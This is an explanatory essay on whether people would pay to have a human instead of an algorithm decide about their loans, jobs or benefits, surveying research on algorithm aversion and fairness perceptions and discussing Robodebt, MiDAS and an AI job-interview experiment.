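# Paying to escape algorithmic decisions: machine judgement, human review and what each gets wrong

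## Automated decisions, human review and the value of switching between them

Software now makes many decisions that loan officers, recruiters and clerks used to make, such as who gets credit, who gets an interview and whose suspended account is restored. An automated decision is a decision about a person in which software determines the outcome and no one weighs the case first. The decision subject is the person it concerns. Some decision subjects would rather have a person decide, and some of them will give up money, wages or time for that. Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on what that person has the power to do and on the kinds of errors people and machines each make.

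Suppose a woman applies online for a loan to replace her car, and the lender's software rejects her application within a minute. The lender offers to have an underwriter, an employee who assesses the risk of loans, read the application for $75. The underwriter may reverse the decision, but the answer will take four days. She has to decide whether to pay for the review.

Lenders already issue near-instant refusals and review some applications by hand. newmoney's *Καταναλωτικά δάνεια* ("consumer loans") describes a Greek consumer who tried to buy a motorbike in instalments and was refused almost immediately, although he said he had no overdue debts. New Silver's *Why was my loan not approved?*, a help page for the lender's applicants, explains that missing automatic approval is not a denial, because staff can still review the application by hand. Charging applicants for human review is speculative,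 but lenders have an obvious reason to want a fee. EnterpriseAM's *Can AI promise Egypt’s lenders more borrowers and fewer bad loans?* (2026) cites a World Bank Group finding that the cost of staff time to assess small loans individually can take up most of what a lender earns on each one.

Whether her refusal counts as automated depends on how the lender reached it. Financiarul's *Valentin Ionescu cere ca un om să explice deciziile de credit*, on a December 2026 statement by the president of Romania's Institute of Financial Studies, distinguishes a program that flags a risk to an employee, who then studies the file, from a program that decides alone. The distinction is less clear in practice, because a decision is effectively automated if the employee confirms every flag without reading the file.

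### Three things sold as "a human"

Human review means that a person with the power to change the result examines a case, either in place of the machine's decision or after it. The underwriter in the offer would examine the case after the machine has ruled, but she could instead have decided it from the start. Crediful's *Credit Card Reconsideration Lines for 2026* describes the American version of this later review for credit cards, in which applicants can phone a representative who has the authority to go through an application and reverse an automated denial.

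Firms also offer a person who can only explain the result or pass on a complaint. The Greek buyer seems to have had this kind of help: bank staff told him that an algorithm had assessed his application unfavourably. Taking a complaint further may not help much. HSBC declined a loan to a Mr J and gave credit scoring as the main reason. His case went to the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service, which handles disputes between customers and financial firms. He objected to the lack of feedback and support when lenders use automated systems. The ombudsman understood his points but could not require HSBC to disclose the commercially sensitive details behind the score, so Mr J still did not learn what had counted against him.

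A buyer should find out whether the person on offer will make the decision, review it or only explain it, since someone who only explains it cannot change the chances of a better outcome. People may also see a reviewed decision as less fair than one made by a person. In one study covered by the systematic review *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), human oversight made an algorithm's decisions seem fairer, but people still ranked purely human decisions higher.

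### What a switch is worth

For the decision subject, the sum looks like this:

> Value of switching = (chance of the wanted result with a person − chance with the machine) × value of that result + procedural value + status value − fee − cost of delay

The value of the result is how much better off she would be with the loan than with her next best option, which might be a more expensive loan or taking the bus. The size of the loan doesn't measure this, because she has to pay it back. Procedural value is what being heard and treated with respect is worth to her, apart from the result. Participants in *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020), a study of how people see algorithmic deciders, sometimes described a decision with no human in it as devaluing the person who received it. Status value is whatever she would pay because others cannot have the same thing, which is probably close to zero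 for a car loan.

Start with an applicant who picks her decider before anyone has ruled. Say the loan is worth $2,000 to her, and her chance of approval is 30% with the machine and 36% with an underwriter. The switch raises her chance by six percentage points, and 0.06 × $2,000 = $120. That is what switching is worth to her before dignity or rank counts for anything, and before she has paid the fee. (The sum assumes that she neither dreads nor enjoys risk, so that a 6% chance of $2,000 is as good to her as $120 in hand.)

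A review is worth more to the woman once the software has refused her, because her chance with the machine has dropped from 30% to zero unless she reapplies. Its value now depends on how often reviewers reverse a refusal. Suppose the lender's reviewers leave the approvals alone and reverse enough refusals to raise total approvals from 30% to 36%. They then reverse 6 refusals in 70, about 8.6%, which makes a review worth about $171 to her, or $96 after the $75 fee. But if she has to rent a car at $25 a day during the four-day wait, the rental costs $100 and the review leaves her $4 worse off, unless being heard is worth something to her.

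The first term can also be negative. According to EnterpriseAM, AI models can assess people with little or no credit history from data such as how they pay their phone and utility bills. An underwriter with only the conventional file might well refuse such a person. If her chance of approval is 30% with the machine and 24% with the underwriter, even a free switch costs her $120, and she should be willing to pay to keep the machine.

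All of these chances are applicants' beliefs, because hardly any applicant knows a lender's reversal rate. Bansak and Paulson (2024), in *Public Attitudes on Performance for Algorithmic and Human Decision-Makers*, had about 9,000 Americans choose between deciders for bank loans and for pre-trial release. A sizeable group believed that human deciders do better in the real world, and a group of roughly the same size believed that algorithms do. People tended to prefer the decider they believed was better. Two applicants with identical files could therefore disagree about whether the same switch would help or hurt them.

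### Favourable decisions and correct ones

The formula has no term for whether the woman would repay the loan, so the $171 she was willing to pay beforehand is the same either way. She is paying for a favourable decision, while everyone else wants a correct one, which means lending to people who would repay and refusing those who would not. If she would have repaid, a reviewer who approves her corrects a mistake, and the lender gains too. If she would have defaulted, approving her is a mistake, the lender loses money, and she may well end up worse off than if she had taken the bus.

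New Silver's list of common reasons why automatic approval fails includes a credit freeze, which can keep the lender from seeing an applicant's record, and a score below the lender's minimum. Applicants in either situation would pay for a human review. A reviewer who gets a freeze lifted adds information the software lacked, but one who approves an applicant despite a low score may have noticed something the software missed or may just be lenient.

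Applicants can benefit from both bias and noise in human review. Bias is error that leans the same way across cases, as when a reviewer is too lenient and approves too many people. Noise is unwanted variation between judgements of the same case, by different people or by one person at different times. It can help applicants because the people who ask for a review are those the machine refused. Even if reviewers are no more lenient than the software on average, and only vary around the same standard, some refusals will become approvals, while approved applicants lose nothing because their cases aren't reviewed. Participants in *A cold, technical decision-maker* reasoned similarly. They saw people as more variable than algorithms, and approaching several people as another way to get a favourable decision, whereas they expected an institution's algorithm to be consistent.

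The conflict is harsher when the number of places is fixed. If ten candidates will get interviews, a candidate who gets one by paying for a more lenient reviewer displaces someone else, and her gain doesn't show whether the better candidate was chosen.

Decision subjects care about more than their own gain. In *Ruled by robots*, Chugunova and Luhan (2024) had pairs of participants earn money through luck, effort and talent, and then let either an uninvolved person or an algorithm redistribute the earnings between them. Participants' ratings of the result followed mainly their own material interest and their own ideals of fairness. They tolerated decisions that some recognisable principle could explain, and reacted very badly to decisions that fitted none. This limits self-interest only weakly, though, because, as Chugunova and Luhan also point out, people can always argue that a decision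 in their own favour is the morally better one.

### Taking a machine's advice and accepting its verdict

Researchers use two opposing terms for people's attitudes to machine judgement. Algorithm aversion is preferring a human's judgement to a machine's even when the machine's is at least as good, and algorithm appreciation is preferring a machine's judgement to a human's of the same quality. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, note that people also use "aversion" when nobody knows which performs better, and even when humans perform better, in which case avoiding the algorithm seems sensible. A refused applicant may also prefer a less accurate judge because that judge is more likely to approve her, which is not a mistake given what she wants.

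A bigger problem with these studies is that the people choosing between human and machine are not the people being judged. The term "algorithm aversion" comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In its first experiment, participants acted as business school admissions officers. They forecast how well past students had done and chose whether their own forecasts or a statistical model's would determine their bonus, which was $1 for each of ten forecasts within five percentiles of the truth. Participants who had seen the model perform, and therefore err, were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it beat the human. This is good evidence about people who use a forecasting tool, but the students had no say, so the experiment doesn't show what they would have chosen.

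The founding work on appreciation has the same limit. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked participants to guess a person's weight from a photograph, gave them an estimate of 163 pounds, and let them revise. They measured how far people moved:

> Weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess)

Participants estimated a person's weight from a photograph, then revised their estimates after receiving advice. On average, they moved 45% of the way toward the advice when they believed it came from an algorithm, and 30% when they believed it came from other people. At 45%, someone who guessed 143 pounds and was advised 163 would revise the guess to 152. These estimates had no consequences for the person in the photograph. People can also reject advice, whereas a loan applicant facing an automated decision does not have the final say. Someone could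 therefore welcome a machine's advice but object to having one decide her mortgage application, or reject its advice but accept its decision.

Many later writers have blurred this distinction. Logg and colleagues complain that other researchers cite Dietvorst and colleagues as proof of a general aversion, although participants in the control conditions of those experiments, who had no experience of either forecaster, chose the model more often than the human. Reviews of the field also mix different kinds of aversion. *A Systematic Review of Algorithm Aversion in Augmented Decision Making*, which covers 61 articles published between 1950 and 2018, defines aversion as the reluctance of human forecasters to use superior but imperfect algorithms, which leaves out the people the decisions are about. Jussupow, Benbasat and Heinzl (2020), in *Why Are We Averse Towards Algorithms?*, count three behaviours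 as aversion: choosing humans, using their support more often and rating their actions more favourably.

Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled 440 results on how consumers respond to AI and found a small average aversion, about a fifth of a standard deviation. They conclude that the resistance is often an artefact of how researchers study it. That average is not a reliable forecast of what refused borrowers would do. There is much less direct evidence on them, and Chugunova and Luhan describe research on the preferences of people subject to such decisions as only starting to emerge.

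### Measuring willingness to pay

Willingness to pay is the most someone would give up, in money, wages or time, to get one option instead of another. People who are simply asked for a figure lose nothing if they get it wrong, so economists have looked for ways to give their answers consequences.

One method is the incentivised bid, in which a participant names the highest price she would pay for a human decider. A computer then draws a price at random. If the draw is at or below her bid, she pays the drawn price and a human decides; if it is above, she keeps her money and the machine decides. Her bid determines whether she buys but not the price she pays, so she does best by bidding exactly what the switch is worth to her. Suppose it is worth $120. If she bids $150 and the draw is $140, she pays $20 more than the switch is worth to her. If she bids $80 and the draw is $100, she misses the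 chance to buy it for $20 less than it is worth to her. The method's weakness is that laboratories can afford stakes of only a few dollars, and few participants' loans or jobs depend on the result.

A discrete choice experiment can present large hypothetical stakes. Respondents choose repeatedly, or in large numbers, between options whose features the researcher varies at random, and a statistical model estimates how much each feature adds to or subtracts from an option's appeal. If one feature is a fee, dividing the appeal added by a human decider by the appeal lost per dollar gives the dollar value respondents place on having a human decide. For example, if a human decider adds 0.6 points of appeal and every $10 of fee removes 0.1, that value is $60. The features need not include a fee. *Beyond Algorithm Aversion* (Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen, 2025) has participants weigh control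 against profit. A participant might choose between a human expert who only advises, with a promised return of 3%, and an algorithm that invests without the participant's approval, with a promised return of 21%.

Respondents to such surveys may make their own assumptions about anything the researcher leaves out. Derek Bambauer and Michael Risch's *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers?*, published by Brookings, describes a survey in which about 4,000 people each faced one of four decisions, including one about a bank loan. Each person was randomly assigned a human or an algorithm and could stay or switch. When respondents had no information about accuracy, 65% chose the human. When told the two were equally accurate, they split about evenly. Much of the preference for humans therefore seems to have been a guess about error rates. To measure procedural value, a survey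 must also state the applicant's own chance of approval with each decider, because an accurate decider may still be likely to refuse her.

Fees that people actually pay avoid the problem of invented stakes. If 100 of 1,000 refused applicants buy the $75 review, it is worth at least $75 to those 100, and presumably less to the rest, provided that they noticed the offer and could afford it. A poor applicant with a great deal to gain may decline a fee that a richer one pays readily. A fee may also buy more than human review. For example, a premium phone line that reaches a person may have a shorter queue as well, and researchers cannot tell from the price how much callers paid for each.

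## Why decisions by machine are resented

When respondents to the Brookings survey were told that a human and an algorithm were equally accurate, most of their preference for the human disappeared. But people can believe a machine is accurate and still resent its decision, and psychologists have proposed several reasons why. Better software would weaken some of these reasons, but others have little to do with the software, so what a human decision would add depends on which reason applies.

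### The particular case

A loan applicant whose income dipped last year because she was nursing her father may worry that software will register only the dip. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019), in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, call this worry uniqueness neglect. They studied it in medical cases ranging from stress assessments and skin cancer to bypass surgery. Participants were less willing to use an automated provider than a comparable human one. The researchers also looked for the sum of money that would make a participant indifferent between the two. People would pay more to switch from the machine to the human than the reverse.

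In one of the later studies, a discrete choice experiment, participants chose among three providers that differed in type, accuracy (81%, 84% or 87%) and price ($20, $40 or $60). In a follow-up paper, *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision process*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020) report the average utilities, meaning the appeal that each feature added or removed: −29.78 for an automated provider, 26.54 for accuracy and −2.24 for price. They rank the type of provider first, accuracy a close second and price a distant third. The ranking probably depends partly on the options offered, since the accuracies differed by at most six percentage points. People would have had more reason to care about accuracy if the machine had been right far more often than the doctor.

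They wrote that follow-up in response to *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider* (Pezzo and Beckstead, 2020), which re-examined three of the original studies. Participants in those studies had compared a human provider with a second provider on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant indifference. When the second provider was a more accurate machine, average ratings ranged from 4.64 to 5.97, so people leaned towards the machine in all six comparisons. Longoni and colleagues replied that they had never claimed people always refuse medical AI, only that greater accuracy increased preference for a machine less than it did for a human. Neither side disputes the data, which suggest that a medical machine starts at a disadvantage that a good enough record can overcome.

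Uniqueness neglect seems to explain part of machines' disadvantage, since participants were happy to use automated care once researchers described it as personalised to the patient's condition.

### People as numbers

Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020) studied a related complaint, that software reduces employees to what it can count. In their first experiment, 199 online participants read about a company that used either an algorithm or its division managers to choose which half of its workforce to promote or lay off. Participants rated the fairness of the algorithm's decisions at 4.21 out of 7 and the managers' at 4.92, a gap of half a standard deviation (d = 0.50).

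They thought the algorithm considered more factors than the managers did, about 7.5 against 6, and gave just as much attention to things like hours worked and client billing. But they also thought it neglected leadership, attitude and potential, and that belief accounted for part of the fairness gap.

The gap was much smaller among people with something closer to a personal stake. Newman and his co-authors emailed the staff of a large private university about a new way of deciding promotions, layoffs and pay, and 1,654 employees completed the survey. Those who read about an HR algorithm rated it 3.35 on average, and those who read about an HR team rated it 3.52 (d = 0.11). With a difference that small, a randomly chosen employee from the HR team group would give a higher rating than one from the algorithm group about 53% of the time, compared with about 64% in the first experiment. Only about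 16% of the staff responded, so the respondents may not represent their colleagues.

The criteria mattered more than who or what applied them. Employees rated processes that emphasised profitability, hours and project completion at 3.30, and those that emphasised leadership, attitude and potential for growth at 3.58 (d = 0.18). This held whether the HR team or the algorithm applied the criteria. Some apparent dislike of machines is therefore dislike of metrics, and people would also resent a manager who relied on them.

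### Unforgiven errors

In experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who saw a model err became less willing to use it. Sunstein and Gaffe call the general pattern asymmetrical forgiveness: people react worse to an algorithm's error than to a person's. This reaction is somewhat reasonable, because a fixed model that misjudges one applicant will misjudge every identical applicant, whereas a loan officer might learn from the mistake or might have made it only because of a bad afternoon. That justifies worrying about a particular flaw, but not switching to a forecaster who makes larger errors overall.

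Later work has looked for ways to restore people's confidence. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) asked 280 people to predict hourly bicycle rentals for a bonus of up to £5. They disclosed that their model was wrong by 80 bikes on average, when average demand was 190. Some participants could only accept or reject the model's predictions, while others could adjust them. About half saw charts of how the weather and the time of day affected the prediction. Being allowed to adjust predictions by up to 50 bikes made people significantly more willing to use the model, but the charts had no significant effect.

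This remedy is for the algorithm's users. The person whose loan or bonus is at stake can't adjust anything, and she may take little comfort from somebody else doing so. In another of Newman's experiments, 189 participants judged ways of allocating bonuses. In one, the HR team could adjust the algorithm's figures by up to 10%, and in another the team made the decision itself and could consult an algorithm if it wished. Participants rated the two algorithm-led processes, with and without the adjustment, as less fair than the two led by people (d = 0.47).

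### The missing hearing

Procedural justice researchers have long held that people accept decisions more readily, and obey the law more, when they think the procedure was fair. A chance to speak is a large part of what makes a procedure seem fair. Automated refusals usually come without one, which suggests that people resent them for that reason rather than because no human made the decision.

In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) ran two experiments in which a large sample of Americans read about a consumer arbitration, a bail decision or a criminal sentence. The researchers varied whether a human or an algorithm ruled, whether the party got a hearing, and whether people could understand how the judge had reached the ruling. Participants saw human judges as fairer. But a hearing raised the ratings of both kinds of judge, and an AI judge that held a hearing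 could be rated about as fair as a human who didn't.

People apparently do not regard speaking to a machine as pointless, and an exploratory analysis in the same article suggests why. Participants' beliefs about how accurate and thorough the judge was explained more of the human advantage than their beliefs about whether the party had a voice or whether the judge understood her. Perhaps people value a hearing largely because it puts the facts before whoever decides. But these participants were reading about somebody else's case, and a defendant pleading for bail before a screen might feel differently.

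### Room for mercy

Some people may want a decision-maker who can set the rule aside for them. Two laboratory experiments with students at a technical university, run in early 2020, separated that wish from a general preference for humans. Pairs of workers earned money by dragging sliders to the middle of a screen, and the computer doubled the earnings of one partner, chosen at random. Other participants had already proposed rules for dividing each pair's money, and a lottery had picked one, but the workers didn't know which. Each worker could pay 10 cents to choose who would apply it, or could express no preference.

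In the first experiment, the human decider could replace the rule at no cost after seeing how the pair had done, while the computer had to apply it unchanged. Of 60 workers, 55% paid for the human and 18% for the computer. In the second, the human would forfeit a €10 payment for changing the rule. Only 14% of 58 workers chose the human, 19% chose the computer and two-thirds had no preference. The human decider lost their appeal when the penalty in practice bound them to the rule.

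The workers may have expected too much of discretion. Only four of the 20 deciders who could change the rule freely did so, and each reinstated the rule they had first proposed. They were imposing their own idea of a fair division, which isn't obviously the same as taking pity on someone who had done badly.

### Suspected cost-cutting

Customers may also resent dealing with a machine because they take automation as a sign that the firm is cutting costs at their expense. Castelo, Boegershausen and colleagues (2023) support this explanation in *Understanding and Improving Consumer Reactions to Service Bots*. They had people deal with real bots and real employees, and found that customers rated the bot's service lower even when it was identical. The difference disappeared when the firm passed on some of the savings through a discount, and customers rated the bot higher when it was plainly better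 than an employee.

These experiments concerned customer service, where the bot usually doesn't decide anything about the customer. But a refused borrower could easily draw the same inference about a lender that has replaced underwriters with an algorithm. If she does, charging her $75 to reach an underwriter who remains would probably confirm it.

### Good news and bad news

*Thumbs Up or Down* (Yalcin, Lim and colleagues, 2022) reports ten studies of favourable and unfavourable decisions, such as accepted and rejected applications. People reacted less warmly to an acceptance from an algorithm than to one from a human, but the difference was smaller for rejections. Managers had predicted a different pattern.

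Their explanation is that applicants can easily take acceptance by a person as a compliment, but find it harder to take an algorithm's acceptance that way. A rejection is easy to blame on the decider, whether that was a person or an algorithm. Newman found no such asymmetry, since the managers' advantage didn't differ reliably between promotions and layoffs, but those participants were judging how a company treated strangers, so they weren't being complimented themselves.

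The customers for human review are people who have just been refused something. If a refusal feels much the same whether a person or a machine made it, they are mostly paying for the chance of a reversal. By contrast, people accepted by a university or an exclusive club might value the acceptance more because a person had chosen them.

### What better software and explanations can repair

Doubts about accuracy are the easiest to remove, at least in principle, by building a better system and publishing its record. Uniqueness neglect also looks treatable, by collecting the facts that make a case unusual and showing that they affected the decision. A machine can give people some kind of hearing. It could also have a route for exceptions, but somebody would have to write the exceptions in advance, and the student workers seem to have wanted a decider who could respond to things nobody had foreseen.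 Improving the code will not convince customers that the firm automated for their benefit.

Explaining a decision doesn't always make it seem fairer. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, interpretable rulings narrowed the gap in perceived fairness between human and AI judges. Henning and Langenbach, in *Bridging the Human–AI Fairness Gap*, likewise find that giving reasons makes public decisions seem fairer. But Bohlen and colleagues' charts of a model's workings had little effect. Newman also gave 197 students a detailed account of a performance review, including the sales figures and the videos in which employees put their results in context, and the students still rated an algorithm's review as less fair than a manager's (d = 0.39). The results may differ because a reason for a ruling tells someone why she in particular lost and gives her something to dispute, while a list of inputs or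 a chart of the model's workings doesn't.

Adding a person to the process more reliably makes decisions seem fair. *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2022) compared fairness ratings for decisions about policing, school admissions and refugee placement at four levels of human involvement. Fully automated decisions got the lowest ratings. Officials who used a machine's prediction but always did their own analysis got the highest, above officials working alone. Lavanchy, Reichert and colleagues similarly found in four studies that people in the role of job applicants thought algorithm-driven recruitment less fair than recruitment by humans with an algorithm's help.

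A human reviewer may not have to do much to make a decision seem fair. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on sentencing, bail and arbitration, with 7,651 participants. When a human had the final say over an algorithm's recommendation, the fairness gap closed even if the human's scrutiny was minimal, although for some groups of participants it closed only partly. This seems at odds with the bonus experiment, in which a 10% adjustment wasn't enough to make the algorithm acceptable. The most likely explanation is that a judge with the final say can reject the recommendation outright, while an HR team limited to a 10% adjustment can't. The result should worry anyone who uses perceived fairness to test a procedure, because an institution could satisfy the public with a reviewer who barely reads the files.

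### Robodebt

The experiments mostly involve imaginary decisions. Two government systems show what resentment looks like when the decisions are real and wrong.

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme checked for welfare overpayments by comparing the earnings people had reported each fortnight with annual income data from the tax office. Where the two didn't match and the person supplied no further details, the system spread the annual income evenly across the year's 26 fortnights and calculated a debt from the result.

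Suppose a woman had no work for 13 fortnights and then earned A$1,000 a fortnight for the next 13. The system would average her annual income of A$13,000 to A$500 a fortnight, including the fortnights in which she had truthfully reported no income, and then bill her for benefits she had been entitled to. To clear herself, she might have to produce payslips that were several years old.

The law did not allow the government to establish debts this way. A 2021 Federal Court judgment recorded that the government had unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, called the scheme "crude and cruel" and found it neither fair nor legal. Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging didn't fit the legislation. Besides refunding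 the money, the government agreed to pay A$112 million in a first class-action settlement. In September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million, after the claimants reopened the case because of evidence from the Royal Commission.

### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The software searched for discrepancies between what claimants and employers had reported, and treated many of them as fraud. It sent claimants a questionnaire, often through an online account they had stopped checking once they found work. If they missed the ten-day deadline, it could find them guilty with no employee involved. The penalty was four times the disputed benefit, plus interest, and the state seized wages and tax refunds to collect it.

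The agency later reviewed its fraud findings and concluded that 85% of the 40,195 made by the system alone, up to August 2015, were wrong. It also concluded that 44% of the 22,589 findings in which employees had played some part were wrong, for a total of about 44,000 false findings. The agency refunded roughly $21 million, and in January 2024 a court gave final approval to a separate $20 million settlement for people whose money the state had seized.

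### The error or the automation

People resent decisions by machine partly because a machine made them. One experiment on risk assessments comes close to testing whether people would resent the same errors as much if clerks had made them. Participants judged identical predictions that came from either an analyst or a model, and saw the model's as less fair. The difference tended to be larger when the errors were biased against a group.

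This effect was probably not the main cause of the anger in Australia or Michigan, though. The gaps in these experiments are mostly half a standard deviation or less. A false accusation of fraud with a fourfold penalty would enrage nearly anyone, even if a clerk had signed the letter. The employees who took part in Michigan's decisions roughly halved the error rate, but it was still 44%, and the people they wrongly accused faced the same penalties. In Australia, people made the worst decisions, and much of the anger was directed at the ministers and officials who kept an unlawful scheme going.

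Automation multiplied the errors and made them harder to contest. Before Robodebt, the Australian department carried out about 20,000 such reviews a year, and staff often contacted employers to check the figures. At its height, Robodebt started about that many in a week. Clerks using the same bad formula would have wronged far fewer people before somebody noticed, and some of them would presumably have objected. In both cases, the burden of proof also fell on people who couldn't reach anyone with the authority to hear them. The complaint about the missing hearing therefore seems well founded, although a machine that accepted evidence and corrected its errors would have resolved much of it.

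### Where public opinion stands

In surveys, people object most when a machine makes the final decision. In a Pew Research Center survey of about 11,000 American adults, published in April 2023, 71% opposed letting AI make final hiring decisions and 7% were in favour. Fewer opposed letting AI review job applications, with 41% against and 28% in favour. Yet 47% thought AI would do better than humans at treating all applicants in the same way, and only 15% thought it would do worse. An older European survey found the same combination of beliefs. Respondents chose between two statements, and 64% picked the one saying that they felt uneasy about computers making decisions about them, even though algorithms might be objective.

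People feel much the same about algorithms in lending as in hiring. In a 2024 survey by Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, about two-thirds of respondents said they would be uncomfortable with a bank using an algorithm to decide whether they qualified for a loan. Some 91% wanted a way to correct the data behind an algorithm's decision. More generally, Pew found in 2025 that half of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021.

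Respondents in these surveys did not have to give anything up. Someone who opposes automated lending in a survey might still choose an instant automated decision over a four-day wait for an underwriter.

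## Whom people choose when they can pick the decider

Some researchers have let people pick who will decide about them, in a few cases with real money or a real job at stake. Clear majorities picked a machine to divide their earnings and to interview them for work. But people more often picked a person when they were competing with a rival to be hired in an online experiment, and when they imagined a decision without knowing how the two compared on cost or accuracy.

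### An algorithm to divide the money

In Chugunova and Luhan's redistribution experiment, the people choosing the decider had their own money at stake. The researchers recruited 212 participants, nearly all students, through the University of Hamburg, and made 20 of them deciders. The other 192 earned tokens from a coin toss, from counting zeros and from a puzzle taken from an intelligence test. In each of six rounds, they were paired with a new partner, saw what both had earned, and chose a person or an algorithm to divide it. When partners disagreed, a random draw determined whose choice counted. Their pay depended on one randomly selected round, and the average participant earned €8.72 for 45 minutes.

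The human decider was a stranger who was paid a flat fee and told to decide fairly. The algorithm imitated the survey answers of 506 people in Britain and Germany. For example, if one partner had earned 100 tokens through effort and the other none, 76% of those surveyed would have left the tokens as they were, so the algorithm did the same with a probability of 76%. Participants knew that the algorithm followed a survey, but not exactly how.

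Participants picked the algorithm in about 64% of their 1,152 choices. Chugunova and Luhan had expected fear of human prejudice to drive people towards it. To test this, they had everyone choose a favourite from two paintings at the start, a standard way of making strangers feel they belong to different groups. In some sessions, the partners and the decider could all see who had picked which painting. The algorithm's share was 64% in these sessions and 63% in the others. Even participants with the most to fear, those whose partner shared the decider's taste when they did not, chose the algorithm only 65% of the time. People did notice the danger, since those in sessions where painting choices were visible rated the eventual decisions about a third of a point lower on a seven-point scale.

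Most participants chose the algorithm, but they then liked the humans' decisions better. After controlling for how the tokens were divided, satisfaction and perceived fairness were each about a quarter of a point higher when a person had made the decision. Whether participants got the decider they had chosen made no difference. The algorithm also produced more of the divisions that people strongly disliked. Because it handled each kind of token separately, 13% of its decisions followed no consistent principle, compared with 3% of the humans' decisions. In an earlier version of the paper, Chugunova and Luhan report that participants rated one decision again after learning what the tokens were worth in euros. The more money they had made, the more their ratings rose.

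The majority's preference for the algorithm is less surprising because participants were comparing the pooled judgement of several hundred people with one stranger's idea of fairness. Those who disliked risk were no more likely to choose the algorithm, so people probably weren't choosing it just to avoid a stranger with unusual views. Unlike this algorithm, a lender's scoring model doesn't represent anyone's view of what applicants deserve. The human decider also saw only the tokens, so choosing a person gave participants no chance to explain anything. Participants who had earned more than their partner through effort or talent were more likely to choose the person, perhaps because they hoped a human would respect how they had earned it.

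### A manager or an algorithm to do the hiring

Dargnies, Hakimov and Kübler (2024), in *Aversion to Hiring Algorithms*, studied this choice in a setting closer to a labour market. Participants acting as workers did two tasks and then a job that combined them. Each worker competed with another to be hired, and chose whether an algorithm or a participant acting as a manager would pick between them. Workers chose the manager more often.

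More workers chose the algorithm when they knew that it didn't use gender to predict how well they would do the job. Chugunova and Luhan note that the preference for the algorithm rose among all participants, not only those of the sex that stood to lose from the prediction. Explaining in detail how the algorithm worked had no such effect. Apparently these workers didn't assume that a machine was impartial, but were reassured by the removal of an input they considered illegitimate. Many hiring models leave out gender but use information that correlates with it, such as gaps in employment, and it's unclear whether workers would find those models equally reassuring.

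### Price, speed and accuracy

Bansak and Paulson's 9,000 respondents chose between deciders with stated track records. For bail, a record included how many released defendants went on to commit crimes, and for loans, how many borrowers defaulted. It also included how often the decider wrongly turned down white people and, separately, members of minorities. When the records were equal, respondents leaned towards the human. They gave each part of the record much the same relative importance whether the decider was a person or an algorithm. People therefore seem to want much the same performance from either, although they disagree about which will perform well.

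People consider more than records. *Worse Than Human?*, by Bambauer and Risch, gives a fuller account of the survey they summarised for Brookings. Respondents could keep the decider the survey assigned them or switch. Besides the bank loan, the imagined decisions concerned a coffee shop's gift card for its customer of the month, a traffic fine and a place in a clinical trial of a promising treatment.

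People readily switched to the algorithm when it was cheaper, faster or more accurate, and cost influenced them more than accuracy did. Higher stakes made them slightly more likely to choose the human, but the stakes mattered less than which decider the survey had happened to assign at the start, because many people kept the one they were given. This makes it hard to infer customers' preferences from their choices, since more applicants will "choose" the algorithm if a lender makes it the default. Letting the decider see private information had no significant effect, which is odd given how much people say they care about privacy.

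One result is hard to reconcile with the even split that the Brookings summary reports between equally accurate deciders. When respondents learned that both deciders had low error rates, 60% still chose the human, and when both had high error rates, 64% did, barely different from the 65% who chose the human without knowing either error rate. The preference for a person is therefore probably not just a guess about who makes fewer mistakes, although the summary alone would suggest it is. Bambauer and Risch suspect that it combines that guess with a belief that people ought to make such decisions. Either way, the preference is mild, because a modest practical advantage was enough to overturn it.

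These were imaginary decisions, and the survey deliberately left out grave ones such as criminal sentencing.

### Seventy thousand job applications

Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, report a test with real consequences and a far larger sample. They worked with PSG Global Solutions, a firm that recruits staff for other companies, on 48 postings for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. According to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI recruitment, the firm received 70,884 applications, and 67,056 were eligible and entered the experiment. The experiment randomly assigned 53,660 applicants to an interview with either a human recruiter or an AI, leaving about 13,400 who could choose.

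The AI was a voice agent called Anna, which told applicants at the start that it was an AI. It used the same guide as the recruiters, covering eligibility, career goals, experience and education, and could ask follow-up questions. Applicants then took a standardised test of language and analytical skills. In every group, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and the test and decided whether to make an offer. Applicants knew this, so they were choosing only who would interview them.

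Of the applicants who had a choice, 78% picked the AI interviewer. The average applicant had a better chance of an offer with the AI. Recruiters made offers to 9.73% of applicants randomly assigned to the AI and 8.70% of those randomly assigned to a human interviewer, a 12% increase. Applicants in the AI group were also 18% more likely to start a job and 17% more likely to have one that lasted at least a month. The firm's recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse on offers and retention. In a revised version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that workers hired through AI interviews were no less productive.

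The extra offers could have come from better interviews or from more lenient recruiters. The AI covered the required topics in 42% of interviews, against 39% for human interviewers, and its conversations had more of the features that predicted an offer when humans did the interviewing. Recruiters also scored the AI's interviews higher, mostly because fewer people got low scores and more got medium ones. However, recruiters had conducted the human-led interviews they scored, and they may have been harsher after sitting through a dull conversation than after reviewing one. Among people who accepted an offer, those interviewed by the AI were 6% more likely to start and 6% more likely to be there a month later. If recruiters had only become more lenient, the extra recruits should have dropped out more.

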